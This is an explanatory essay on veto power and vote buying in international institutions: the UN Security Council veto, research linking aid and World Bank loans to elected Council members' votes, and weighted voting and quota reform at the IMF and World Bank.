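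Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rule does not require a vetoing state to explain itself, but Security Council Report found that through 2025 every vetoing state had chosen to speak.

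The rule has not visibly made vetoes rarer, if that was its aim. Sievers and Daws count seventeen draft resolutions and three amendments vetoed between the rule's adoption and September 2025, and the seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986. There might have been even more vetoes without the rule, since the wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave the permanent members much to disagree about. At the Assembly's debate on the Iran panel in October 2026, its president conceded that the rule "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

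Two voluntary pledges on Security Council voting in cases of mass atrocity have wide support, but China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every publicly recorded veto since 1990, have signed neither. A French and Mexican declaration, supported by 107 states, calls on the permanent members not to use the veto in such cases. France is the only permanent member that supports it. A separate code of conduct commits its 130 supporters, including France and Britain, not to vote against credible draft resolutions aimed at ending or preventing genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain had not cast a veto for a quarter of a century when the pledges began in 2015, so signing required little change in how they voted.

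The Charter already contains a stronger restraint in Article 27(3), which requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully. Members obeyed at first, with eight recorded cases between 1946 and 1951. Compliance then faded, and one scholar identified sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Argentina cited the rule in 1960 when it declined to vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory, but members have rarely followed it since. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no other Council member mentioned the rule when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suspects that the other permanent members did not want it applied to them later.

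The rule does not cover sanctions or the use of force, and the Charter never defines a "party to a dispute". According to Security Council Report, Liechtenstein and thirteen other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution in March 2026 that would define the term. Even full compliance with the rule would not prevent many vetoes, because a state that shields an ally can usually say that it isn't a party to the ally's dispute.

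### Capture or the price of membership

Critics of the veto can point to unequal treatment of similar cases. In December 1989, three permanent members blocked condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. Less than a year later, the Council authorized force against Iraq for invading Kuwait. The cases differ, since Iraq annexed Kuwait and the United States did not annex Panama, but the Council could not even express disapproval of the Panama invasion. Ecuador has argued that a veto against all ten elected members violates the will of the wider UN, which elects them to act on its behalf.

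Defenders reply that the Council would not have existed without the veto. The League of Nations had struggled without the United States, and the great powers made clear in 1945 that they would not accept a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that they could defeat the veto but would have to report at home that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his copy. The veto also stops a majority from ordering military action against a great power, which could start a much larger war. It was less restrictive than the League's unanimity rule. Russia adds that the veto forces members to compromise.

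Nobody can test whether the great powers would have stayed out of the United Nations without a veto, but they had a strong incentive to exaggerate the threat. The argument also justifies a narrower veto than the one they got. A state has a strong claim to block a war that its own army might have to fight. It has a weaker claim to block proposals for peaceful settlement, which several states at the founding conference tried to exempt from the veto, and a still weaker claim to block the choice of a Secretary-General or close a monitoring panel.

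Most vetoes cause deadlock rather than capture, and every UN member accepted the veto rule on joining. That defence is weaker when a permanent member votes on its own dispute where Article 27(3) requires it to abstain, because it is breaking the UN Charter, the treaty that gives it the veto. Russia's veto ending the panel of experts on North Korea sanctions comes closest to capture, even though no rule forbade it. Russia had voted for the sanctions, which still bound every UN member, and its veto removed the experts who had reported it for breaking them.

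## Buying the votes of elected Security Council members

A permanent member can block a resolution alone, but it needs elected members' votes to pass one, and it often wants more of those votes than the rules require. Many elected members are poor countries that rely on foreign aid and World Bank loans, so a rich permanent member can offer them more money or threaten to cut what they receive. Because governments rarely admit to such trades, researchers have mostly looked for evidence of them in aid data.

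In *All Necessary Means*, another excerpt from his memoirs, James Baker (1995) admits to spending three weeks in November 1990 "cajoling, extracting, threatening, and occasionally buying votes" for the use of force against Iraq. Nine votes would have been enough, but he feared that a divided Council would let Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, pose as the victim of an American and Israeli vendetta. He was also in a hurry because the United States held the Council's presidency in November and Yemen would take over in December.

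In the meetings Baker recounts in detail, he used warnings more than money. He told Colombia's president that it would be "extremely disappointing" if Colombia and the United States voted differently, and left with a promise of support. Malaysia's foreign minister flew thirty hours to see him in Los Angeles and asked whether a disagreement would affect relations between their countries. Baker replied that the vote was important to the United States and should be important to Malaysia too. Colombia and Malaysia both voted yes. Abdallah al-Ashtal, Yemen's ambassador, told Paul that Ethiopia's poor relations with Washington had also suddenly improved.

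### What Yemen lost

Most of Yemen's losses came from its Arab neighbours and began months before the vote, but Yemen became the standard example of a country punished for voting the wrong way. The New York Times quoted an American official as saying that the vote would be "the most expensive vote you'll ever take".

Saudi Arabia, which had no seat on the Council, cut its aid to Yemen in August 1990 because it took Yemen's neutrality as an affront, according to MERIP's *Yemen Unification and the Gulf War* (1991). It then withdrew Yemenis' special rights to live and work in the kingdom, and by al-Ashtal's count 900,000 of them went home. Yemen's refineries, which had depended on Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil, practically stopped working. Ten days before the vote, Yemen's prime minister expected the crisis to cost the country $289 million in foreign aid in 1990 and $421 million in 1991, according to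 MEES's *Gulf Crisis Costs Yemen $290mn in Foreign Aid* (1990). The $70 million that Baker threatened to withhold was a sixth of the 1991 figure.

Baker tried favours as well as threats. He reminded Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, that Washington had kept the newly unified country off its terrorism list, although South Yemen had been on it. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had also raised the expulsions with the Saudi government, without success. Saleh rejected the resolution in front of the press after giving Baker lunch on Thanksgiving.

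Yemen's income per head fell from more than $600 on the eve of unification in 1990 to about $300 during the decade, and its poverty rate doubled. Carapico (2006), in *No Quick Fix*, attributes the fall mainly to the loss of foreign aid and remittances. She describes American aid as "pretty paltry" beside Kuwaiti hospitals and Saudi schools, so the American cut can explain only a small part of it. She also counts that cut as one of two occasions on which Washington suspended aid because Yemen opposed American or Israeli military action against other Arabs. This supports the view that the United States was punishing Yemen for its whole position on the war, of which the vote was the most visible part.

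The punishment may still have influenced other governments. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Yemen Déjà Vu All Over Again*, a commentary hostile to American policy, reports that UN diplomats still spoke of the "Yemen precedent" twenty years later. When a threat works, the country votes as asked and keeps the aid it already had, so the threat costs nothing and doesn't show up in the aid figures. Studies that look for extra aid will therefore miss some of the pressure on elected members.

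### Why two-year seats make a good test

Comparing aid to countries on and off the Council would prove little, because countries that serve frequently differ from those that serve rarely in many ways that also affect their aid. Between 1946 and 2001, Brazil served for sixteen years and Paraguay for two. Kuziemko and Werker note that researchers studying the US Congress have the same difficulty. A district may receive more military spending because its representative sits on the defence committee, but the representative may also have sought the seat because the district already depended on such spending.

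The Council's rules make it easier to test whether a seat brings a country more aid. An elected member must leave after two years, so researchers can compare its aid before, during and after its term. Countries also start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they can't time their terms to coincide with a crisis. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known that they would be on the Council when the United States sought support for invading Iraq in 2003.

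Which countries join the Council is less random than when they leave, since regional groups choose whom to nominate. But African states mostly take turns, and Dreher, Gould and colleagues (2012) found little evidence that foreign aid or a country's level of development predicted election. Countries involved in wars were less likely to win a seat. If aid doesn't help a country win a seat, a rise in aid during its term is more likely to result from holding the seat.

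### What a seat was worth

Kuziemko and Werker applied this test to American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, a panel of 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year. Their basic equation was

ln(aid) = β × member + country effect + year effect + regional trend

where *member* is 1 in years when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes whatever keeps a country's aid permanently high or low. The year effect removes changes that affect every country at once, and the regional trend lets aid to Africa, say, rise and fall separately from aid to Asia. The estimate of β was 0.466, which means that aid was e^0.466 − 1, or 59 percent, above the country's usual level. Without the country, year and regional terms, Council members appeared to receive 4.6 times as much aid as other countries, so most of that gap had nothing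 to do with being on the Council.

If the United States was paying for votes, it should have paid more when the Council had more important decisions to make. To measure the Council's importance, Kuziemko and Werker counted the New York Times articles in each year that contained both "United Nations" and "Security Council", and divided the years into three roughly equal groups. In the years with the fewest articles, members received no extra aid. In the middle group, the estimate was positive but uncertain. In the years with the most coverage, which included 1960–61 and 1990–94, aid was almost 170 percent above its usual level. On average, a seat brought a developing country about $16 million a year from the United States, and a seat in an important year brought about $45 million.

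They also estimated aid separately for each year around a country's term, this time controlling for war, democracy and income.

| Year | US aid compared with the country's usual level | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | None |
| Year of election | +52% | 10 percent level |
| First year on the Council | +55% | None |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | 1 percent level |
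| First year after leaving | +22% | None |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | None |

This timing counts against two innocent explanations. If a seat brought a poor country more aid by drawing the world's attention to its needs, aid should not fall when the term ends, because the needs would remain. If a country won both a seat and more aid because its international standing was growing, aid should have started to rise before its election and stayed high after its term.

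The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 59 percent average is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its margin of error runs from no increase to about 155 percent. For important years, the range is 14 to over 500 percent. *Foreign Aid and Bribery at the United Nations* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2004), an earlier draft that reported economic aid separately, estimated a 77 percent increase in a typical important year. It also found larger increases for small and undemocratic countries.

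The estimate also depends on how years without American aid are treated. Zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered these years as $1. The smallest real amount in their data was about $13,000, so a country that went from nothing to that amount counts as having a 13,000-fold increase in aid. When they dropped the zero years, the increase in important years shrank from about 170 percent to 40 percent, and countries that served in unimportant years received about 40 percent less than usual, which vote buying does not predict. But dropping those years also excludes any country whose aid began because it joined the Council, which would be the clearest case of vote buying. Other ways of handling the zeros gave increases of 58 and 86 percent in important years, so an effect between 40 and 90 percent is easier to defend than one of 170 percent.

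Economists also worry that this kind of panel data produces false positives. To check for them, *Foreign aid funnel* (Reynolds and Winters, 2016) shuffled the timing of countries' terms in plausible ways and estimated the effect of these imaginary terms on aid. The imaginary terms mostly did not produce increases as large as the real ones. The paper re-tested Vreeland and Dreher's later analyses, not Kuziemko and Werker's original one, but its results make coincidence a less likely explanation for the findings of the whole line of research.

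### The UNICEF result

UN agencies might also give more aid to countries that hold Council seats. This would be closer to capture because the money belongs to an organization with its own mandate. Kuziemko and Werker found that UN development aid rose by an average of 8 percent when a country joined the Council, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In important years it rose by 53 percent, a statistically significant increase.

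They then examined the five largest agencies separately. Only UNICEF showed a clear effect, with 63 percent more aid in important years. The United States had more influence at UNICEF than at the other four. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and in 1995 Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed ending or greatly reducing American funding for every UN organization except UNICEF. The UN Development Programme, which Americans also led until 2000, showed a smaller increase that could have been due to chance.

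The UNICEF result is weaker than the one for American aid. With five agencies and three kinds of year, there are fifteen estimates, and one of them would often be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the effect appears at the agency where American influence was strongest. But donors can earmark their contributions to UN agencies for particular projects, so the extra money may have come from the United States. Kuziemko and Werker say they have not shown that the United States was spending other donors' money. If it was directing only its own money, UNICEF served as a channel for American foreign policy but did not necessarily depart from UNICEF's standards.

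### From seats to votes

A country can hold a seat and vote against the United States, as Yemen did. To test whether aid depended on how members voted, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral or Multilateral*, collected every vote on 2,530 proposed Council resolutions from 1946 to 2015, including 230 that were vetoed and 41 that failed to get enough support. They separated elected members that always voted with the United States in a given year from those that opposed it at least once. Even one disagreement is meaningful because most resolutions pass unanimously.

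Members that always voted with the United States received about 42 percent more American aid and 51 percent more in World Bank loans than usual. IMF loans followed a similar pattern. Members that dissented even once received no statistically significant increase in any of the three. The difference between the two groups was significant for American aid but not for World Bank loans.

Dreher and colleagues use the dirty-work hypothesis to explain why a government that can pay a country directly would go through the World Bank instead. The hypothesis builds on an idea that the economist Roland Vaubel published in 1986. Direct aid to a friendly country attracts little criticism at home, but direct aid to an unfriendly one is easy for the opposition to attack. Few voters know how the World Bank decides on its loans, and a president can blame its staff or its other members. The recipient may also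 want to hide the deal, because a government that usually opposes the United States looks suspicious if it suddenly accepts American money and votes with Washington.

The figures fit this account. Dreher and colleagues measured friendliness partly by how often a country had voted with the United States in the General Assembly. Among loyal Council members, friendly countries received more American aid and unfriendly ones received more money from the World Bank, but neither group received more of both. Loyal voting brought no extra loans from two development banks where the United States has much less influence: the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong. If World Bank loans had risen simply because cooperative countries were better borrowers, these banks should have lent them more too.

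Individual cases are less clear than the averages. Tanzania's American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975, and it supported every resolution that the United States backed. Jordan's more than doubled in 2014, but the refugees then arriving from the war in Syria would have been a reason for more aid anyway. Ecuador's World Bank loans rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, although its president was critical of Washington and its term began only in 1991. Bangladesh's biggest increase came in 1980, just after it had left the Council. Vote buying could still explain this timing, since loans take time to prepare and governments can pay early or late, but an explanation that allows for payment before or after a term is difficult to disprove with single cases.

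The choice of channel also seems to depend on the US Congress, which must approve foreign aid but not World Bank loans. Later research used data from 1961 to 2015 to compare years when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress with years of divided government. The table gives the increases for elected members that never voted against the United States.

| | All years | President's party controls Congress | Divided government |
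|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +33% | +62% | +3% (not significant) |
| World Bank lending | +49% | +6% (not significant) | +67% |

Within these groups, the extra American aid went to friendly countries and the extra World Bank lending to unfriendly ones, as the dirty-work hypothesis predicts. A president who could not get money from Congress apparently turned to the World Bank, but not for friendly countries, perhaps because the Bank already lent generously to them and still larger loans would have stood out. The split leaves few cases in each group. Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency only from 2003 to 2006, and those years provide just nine observations of loyal Council members.

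The World Bank results are better evidence of capture than the American aid results. A government may spend its own aid budget on diplomacy if its legislature allows it, but the World Bank holds money for all its members and is supposed to lend it for development. If the same country gets larger loans while its vote is useful to Washington and smaller ones afterwards, the Bank is treating similar cases differently for a reason outside its mandate. The American congressman Henry Gonzalez said that the Bush administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China in November 1990, immediately after China abstained on the Iraq resolution instead of vetoing it.

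### Payment or reward

None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and a sponsor usually knows the likely result before it asks for a vote. The United States never put its 2003 draft on invading Iraq to a vote, so if it offered money to undecided members, we cannot tell from the voting record whether the offers worked. Dreher and colleagues concede that an unmeasured change might explain both a country's votes and its aid. For example, a new government that wants better relations with Washington might vote with the United States out of conviction and receive more aid for unrelated reasons. Dreher and colleagues try to reduce this problem by comparing countries with similar voting records in the General Assembly, which lowers the estimated increase in American aid from 42 to 33 percent but leaves it significant.

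American aid looks more like a reward than a purchase. It rose most for the closest friends of the United States, whose votes it could expect anyway, and Dreher and colleagues found no sign that countries in the middle received special attention. A buyer trying to change the result would have spent most on undecided countries. A reward can still affect later votes, since governments that expect it have a reason to stay loyal. It may also secure the last few votes for a resolution that would pass without them. Dreher and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Christoph Mikulaschek, which found that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

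Some indirect evidence suggests that aid influences votes. If aid keeps friendly countries loyal, they should dissent more often when Congress is less willing to provide it. From 1946 to 2024, Council members cast about thirteen more votes a year against the American position under divided government than when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Friendly countries also dissented more often in those years. The difference persists after allowing for the number of votes that year, the Cold War and the president's party. But divided governments may also pursue different foreign policies, and some of the extra dissent could be a reaction to those policies.

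In these studies, elected members that vote with the United States get more money, and the timing makes it likely that their Council seat is part of the reason. No one knows how many resolutions would have failed, or never reached a vote, without the money.

### Whether recipients benefit

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found that countries had less economic growth and became less democratic while they served on the Council, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Growth also remained lower for two years after they left. They blamed the extra aid that members received, because a leader who gets money from abroad depends less on taxpayers and can use it to reward supporters.

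Omar Bashir and Darren Lim, also political scientists, disputed this in 2013. They found that the effects did not seem to depend on how much aid a country received, which is hard to explain if aid was the cause. Aid is also a doubtful cause because $16 million a year is too little to slow most economies, though loans would add to it. Something else about serving on the Council, or about the countries that served, may have caused the effects.

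In *Geopolitics, Aid and Growth*, Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2013) found that aid committed during a country's Council term raised growth significantly less than the same amount of other aid, especially in autocracies. Donors with a political motive may accept worse projects or fail to enforce their conditions, and a government that knows its vote is valuable has less reason to carry out unpopular reforms. However, an earlier study summarized in the paper found that World Bank projects begun during Council terms were rated as highly as others, except when the country had been in an economic crisis.

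A Council seat may also change who receives the money within a country. Perrotta Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård, in *Trading favors*, looked at where World Bank projects went within recipient countries. In most years, regions where the leader's ethnic group lived received slightly less than others, but when the country sat on the Council they received more projects and larger sums. The effect came mainly from the part of the Bank that makes ordinary loans, according to Misum's *Trading Favors* (2022), a summary from the Stockholm School of Economics. It was much weaker in the part that gives grants and interest-free loans, which follows stricter rules. The powerful member may therefore get its vote and the recipient's leader a way to reward supporters, while the Bank's other shareholders help to pay for both.

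### Other buyers

Most research concerns the United States, which has long had the largest aid budget and publishes detailed figures. Vreeland and Dreher found that Japan and Germany, which have no permanent seats, also did favours for elected members. Japan has more influence than any other Asian state over the Asian Development Bank, whose loans to Asian countries rose by around 30 percent while those countries served on the Council. A state without a veto arguably has more reason to win over elected members, since it can't block a resolution itself.

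China seems to use other means. According to an essay on Chinese development finance that Vandenbroeck reproduces, countries receive sharply more Chinese aid while they chair regional bodies such as the African Union, but not while they sit on the Security Council. Think UN's *Leader visits and UN Security Council* (2022) describes a study of leaders' visits that concluded that China actively lobbies Council members. According to the study, researchers had missed this because they used methods designed for the United States, such as analyzing aid figures and General Assembly votes. A visit is weaker evidence of vote-buying than a loan, because leaders meet for many reasons, and a visit that brings no money may be ordinary persuasion.

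States that give more foreign aid are also more likely to win election to the Council, according to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025). This may be partly because some donors are better known or more active at the UN. But if aid does win votes in the General Assembly, richer countries can buy seats on the Council, and poorer countries that are elected can sell their votes.

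### After USAID

In 2025 the United States shut down USAID, the agency that ran most of its civilian foreign aid, and cancelled more than 80 percent of the agency's earmarked $63 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). Every estimate of the price of a Council vote in this section comes from 2015 or earlier, so nobody has yet measured how the closure affected vote buying.

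Cancelling aid must have weakened one kind of pressure, because a government can't threaten to withdraw aid it has already cancelled. Other kinds remain, including military assistance, which was part of the aid in Kuziemko and Werker's figures but was not run by USAID. Some of Baker's offers and warnings in 1990 also did not involve money. He mentioned the terrorism list to Yemen and future relations to Malaysia.

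The results for divided government may not apply to the aid cuts of 2025. Washington relied more on the World Bank when Congress withheld aid that the president wanted to give, but in 2025 the administration itself chose to stop most aid. The dirty-work hypothesis also assumes that a government would be embarrassed if the public saw it trading favours with an unfriendly state, and an administration that makes such deals openly has less need of the Bank to hide them.

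## Weighted voting at the IMF and the World Bank

The United States holds a sixth of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. It cannot by itself approve a loan to a friendly government, because approval takes a majority of the votes cast, but it can block changes to the most basic rules, including those that protect its own share of the votes.

### From money to votes

Every IMF member has a quota, which sets how much it must contribute to the Fund and guides how much it can borrow. Quotas are measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's own unit of account. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus a number of "basic votes" that is the same for all members. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes raise its total to 4,459. It therefore has 0.09 percent of the votes with 0.06 percent of the quotas (Yaregal 2026, *IMF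 Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

Members of the World Bank buy shares instead. Each share carries one vote, and each member also receives basic votes, as at the IMF. The figures in the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* imply that Palau had 873 votes in April 2026, 16 from its shares and 857 basic votes. The United States received the same 857 in addition to the votes from its 465,462 shares. Because of basic votes, the United States holds 16.89 percent of the capital but 15.98 percent of the votes. Basic votes make up only about 5.5 percent of the total at each institution, so nearly all votes still depend on money.

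| Member | Share of votes at the IMF | Share of votes at the World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.50% | 15.98% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 6.88% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.75% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.09% |
| France | 4.03% | 3.75% |
| United Kingdom | 4.03% | 3.75% |

The Bank's figures are for its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, in April 2026. The Fund's figures are from about 2024 and had barely changed since April 2017, when the United States had 16.53 percent of the votes, Japan 6.16 and China 6.09, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017).

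On each institution's board of 25 executive directors, the six members in the table have a director of their own. A director who represents several countries must cast all their votes together. In 2017, for example, one IMF director cast Armenia's 2,752 votes along with Belgium's 65,571 and those of at least ten other countries. If a small member disagrees with its group, its votes therefore count for the position it opposes. Some groups are very large. In 2020, two IMF directors between them represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance*, a guide by the Bretton Woods Project (2020), a British group that monitors and often criticizes both institutions. The IMF has since added a third director for the region.

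### What each majority can decide

| Decision | IMF | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and most policies | Half the votes cast | Half the votes |
| Changing quotas or issuing new shares | 85% of all votes | 75% of all votes |
| Amending the founding treaty, for example to change basic votes | 85% of all votes and three fifths of members | 85% of all votes and three fifths of members |

The Fund also requires a 70 percent majority for some decisions, according to *The International Monetary Fund*, a 2022 briefing by the US Congressional Research Service.

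Without the United States, which has 16.5 percent of the votes at the Fund, the other members have 83.5 percent, less than the 85 percent these decisions require. At the Bank, they have 84.02 percent. Without Japan, the next largest member, the others still have more than 93 percent at either institution, so only the United States can block these decisions alone. Other members can block them by combining their votes. Germany, France and the United Kingdom together have 13.4 percent of the Fund's votes and would need just over 1.6 percentage points more.

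Loans are a substantive issue but need only a majority of the Fund's votes, so the Bretton Woods Project's guide overstates the American veto when it states that votes on "substantive issues" need 85 percent. The United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom together have 36 percent of the votes, so even they need support from other directors to approve a loan.

The 85 percent majority is a share of all votes, including those not cast, so a member that does not vote has the same effect as one that votes no. The United States can therefore block a change by not responding.

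### How a blocking share protects itself

The United States would have to agree to lose its veto at the Fund. Reducing the American share of quotas, lowering the 85 percent threshold or increasing basic votes could end the veto, but each of these changes itself needs 85 percent of the voting power.

The 2010 quota reform shows how long other members may have to wait even for a change that preserves the American veto. Finance ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20), the main forum of large economies, agreed on the reform in October 2010, and the Fund's Board of Governors approved it that December. It doubled total quotas to about 477 billion SDRs and moved some votes to emerging economies, but the American share of the votes would fall only from 16.73 to 16.48 percent (IMF 2010). The US Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. The delay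 kept the old distribution of votes in place for five years, although this was not a plan by Washington to keep votes from other countries, since the American government had negotiated and supported the reform.

The American veto is less secure at the Bank, where issuing new shares requires only 75 percent of the vote. The United States could still block new shares if Japan and Germany joined it, since the three together hold 27 percent. If the Bank issued 200,000 new shares and the United States bought none, the American share of the vote would fall to about 14.9 percent, too little for a veto. The Bank considered increases of that size in its latest review, but assumed that the United States would receive some of the shares.

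Increasing basic votes could have a similar effect. Tripling them would give poor countries a modest number of extra votes and cut the American share to about 14.2 percent, ending the United States' veto. Doubling them would leave it with 15.1 percent, enough to keep its veto. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) correctly objects that either change would still leave most votes tied to capital.

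### Where the reviews stand

The Fund must review its quotas at least every five years. The sixteenth review ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent increase for every member, which would not change anyone's share. No increase takes effect until members with 85 percent of the quotas consent in writing (IMF, 2025). The United States has about 17.4 percent, so the increase needs its consent. In April 2026, the chair of the Fund's ministerial committee called for the remaining approvals "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026). In May, the Fund's board extended the deadline to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). The US Treasury was still seeking congressional approval in mid-October (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

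The seventeenth review might redistribute votes, but according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026), it cannot conclude until Congress approves the sixteenth. Developing countries therefore have a reason to want the sixteenth finished even though it offers them no larger share, and the G-24 (2026), which represents them at both institutions, has called for its timely completion. The delay does not reduce what the Fund can lend, because the new quotas would replace money that it now borrows from members.

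Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expected the seventeenth review in 2028. They called it the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares significantly, but noted that the United States and Japan were reluctant to give China a much larger role. Members have agreed to work on a new quota formula. Under the guiding principles that the IMF (2026) published in April, quotas should better reflect members' places in the world economy, but no single review should change any member's share excessively. This makes a series of small changes more likely than one large correction.

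The World Bank's 2025 shareholding review led to no change in members' shares. It compared their actual shares with a formula based 80 percent on the size of their economies and 20 percent on their contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that helps the poorest countries. Of 189 members, 45 had fewer shares than the formula implied and 144 had more, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). The directors examined seventeen possible changes but found too little support for issuing new shares or increasing basic votes. The 2020 review also found too little support for new shares. The next review is due in 2030.

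The 144 overrepresented members hold 52.5 percent of the shares, about twice what they would need to block new shares. Many of them are small countries, so following the formula strictly would mostly move votes to larger economies. The Bank's rules do, however, protect the smallest poor members from losing voting power. Giving China or India a fairer share would therefore do little for the poorest borrowers. Low-income countries together have only 2 percent of the votes at the Bank's main lending arm.

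### Agreement without a vote

The boards of both institutions seldom vote, and they generally don't publish their discussions. The Fund's chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. To decide whether a loan has enough support, the chair has to consider both how many directors are in favour and how many votes they could cast. A proposal supported by 13 of the 25 directors could still fail if they represented small shareholders.

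The Bank's 2025 review shows that vote weights can matter without a formal vote. The directors discussed the review in seminars, retreats and committee meetings for more than a year. In their report, which mentions no formal vote, they rejected new shares because support fell short of 75 percent, and an increase in basic votes because support fell short of 85 percent. They had evidently estimated how a vote would go and treated the estimate as decisive. The report doesn't name the members that objected, so an outsider cannot tell whether the United States stopped the changes or whether other members would have stopped them anyway.

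The directors did agree on several measures that left voting shares unchanged. They approved a working group on low-income countries and five more places in a programme that brings officials from borrowing countries to the Bank for six months. These measures may help poorer members argue their case, but they don't give those members more power to win a vote if they fail to persuade others.

### Choosing the heads

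An American heads the World Bank and a European heads the Fund, by a custom that dates from the founding of both institutions but that neither treaty requires. The United States and the European countries together have close to half the votes, so the custom can continue as long as each side supports the other's candidate. US citizens have also by custom held the Fund's second-highest post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). In 2011, the Fund created another deputy post, which Chinese citizens have held for most of the time since, so China gained a senior position without the United States or Europe giving one up.

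The principles that members endorsed in April 2026 call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent procedure" to choose the Fund's head. G20 leaders promised much the same in 2009, but every head chosen since then has been European, as is the custom. That record is a reason to doubt the view of analysts, reported in ThisDay's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process* (2026), that the principles are a major breakthrough.

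A double-majority rule would threaten the custom more seriously. A candidate for the Bank's presidency would then need the support of a majority of member countries as well as a majority of the votes, as at some other development banks. The directors considered such a rule during the 2025 review, but it would require a treaty amendment and did not have 85 percent support. They agreed instead to formalize improvements from the 2023 selection, when the Bank asked its candidate for a written statement of vision.

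### Should those who pay decide?

Supporters of weighted voting argue, as rich states do before joining, that rich states must be able to trust how an institution will use their money. If each country had one vote, borrowers could give themselves loans on easy terms, and wealthy members might then contribute less, which would hurt borrowers too. Wealthy members' backing helps the World Bank keep its top credit rating, which lets it borrow cheaply and pass on the savings.

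Critics can reply that a country keeps a claim on the money it pays in as its quota. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, which favours the pending increase, notes that the US Treasury treats its quota as an interest-bearing reserve asset, so raising it requires little new spending. Borrowers also help to pay for the institutions, since the Bank uses the interest on its loans to cover its administrative costs. They must also accept the policy changes that lenders require, even though they have few votes on them. *The Governance* (2024), a paper published by the G-24, argues that this imbalance undermines the Fund's ability to act as a cooperative institution.

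Voting shares also no longer match the size of members' economies. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, but it has only about 6 percent of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has offered more money to the parts of these institutions where contributions bring few or no extra votes, so a lack of money does not explain its small share. Opponents of a larger share worry that China would use it to weaken the institutions' impartiality. That may be a good reason to distrust China, but it is a different argument from the principle that those who pay should decide.

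The United States also has fewer votes than the size of its economy would justify, but by choice. It has let its share fall to make room for new members and to reduce what it owes, while keeping the more than 15 percent it needs for a veto. Additional votes apparently mattered less to it than the veto.

The argument from trust is most convincing for loans, where contributors' money is at risk, but the United States has no formal veto over loans. It is less convincing as a reason to let one member block changes to everyone's votes. If contributors will not trust an arrangement in which others can later take away their votes, that would justify protecting each of them from losing votes unfairly, but not letting one of them block every redistribution.

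## Political alignment with the United States and the terms of IMF loans

The United States cannot approve or block an IMF loan with its own votes alone, but many researchers have found that countries politically close to it borrow on better terms. The Fund might favour these countries by agreeing to lend at all, by lending more, by asking for fewer policy changes or by overlooking broken promises. The evidence is strongest for the number of policy changes and weakest for the size of loans.

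A government has to ask for a loan before the Fund's staff can negotiate one. The Fund pays the money in instalments and attaches several kinds of condition. Prior actions are steps the government must take before it receives any money. If it misses a performance criterion, such as a limit on the budget deficit, it gets no further instalments unless the Board grants a waiver. Structural benchmarks cover reforms that are hard to quantify, such as a new banking law, and missing one does not automatically stop the payments.

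### Measuring alignment

Political alignment is how closely one state's foreign policy matches another's. Most studies measure it by how often the two states vote the same way in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, argue that researchers have been misled about American power at the Fund by relying on this measure. Assembly resolutions are rarely binding, so a government risks little when it votes, and its vote is weak evidence of what it would do for the United States. A country can also be very important to Washington without agreeing with it. Copelovitch and Powers name Egypt and Pakistan as strategically important borrowers whose UN votes do not explain the terms they received.

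The Assembly's changing agenda can also distort measures of alignment. In a year with many resolutions on Israel, most countries can seem to move away from the United States even if no government has changed its views. Newer measures reduce this problem by estimating each country's underlying position from the pattern of votes over many years.

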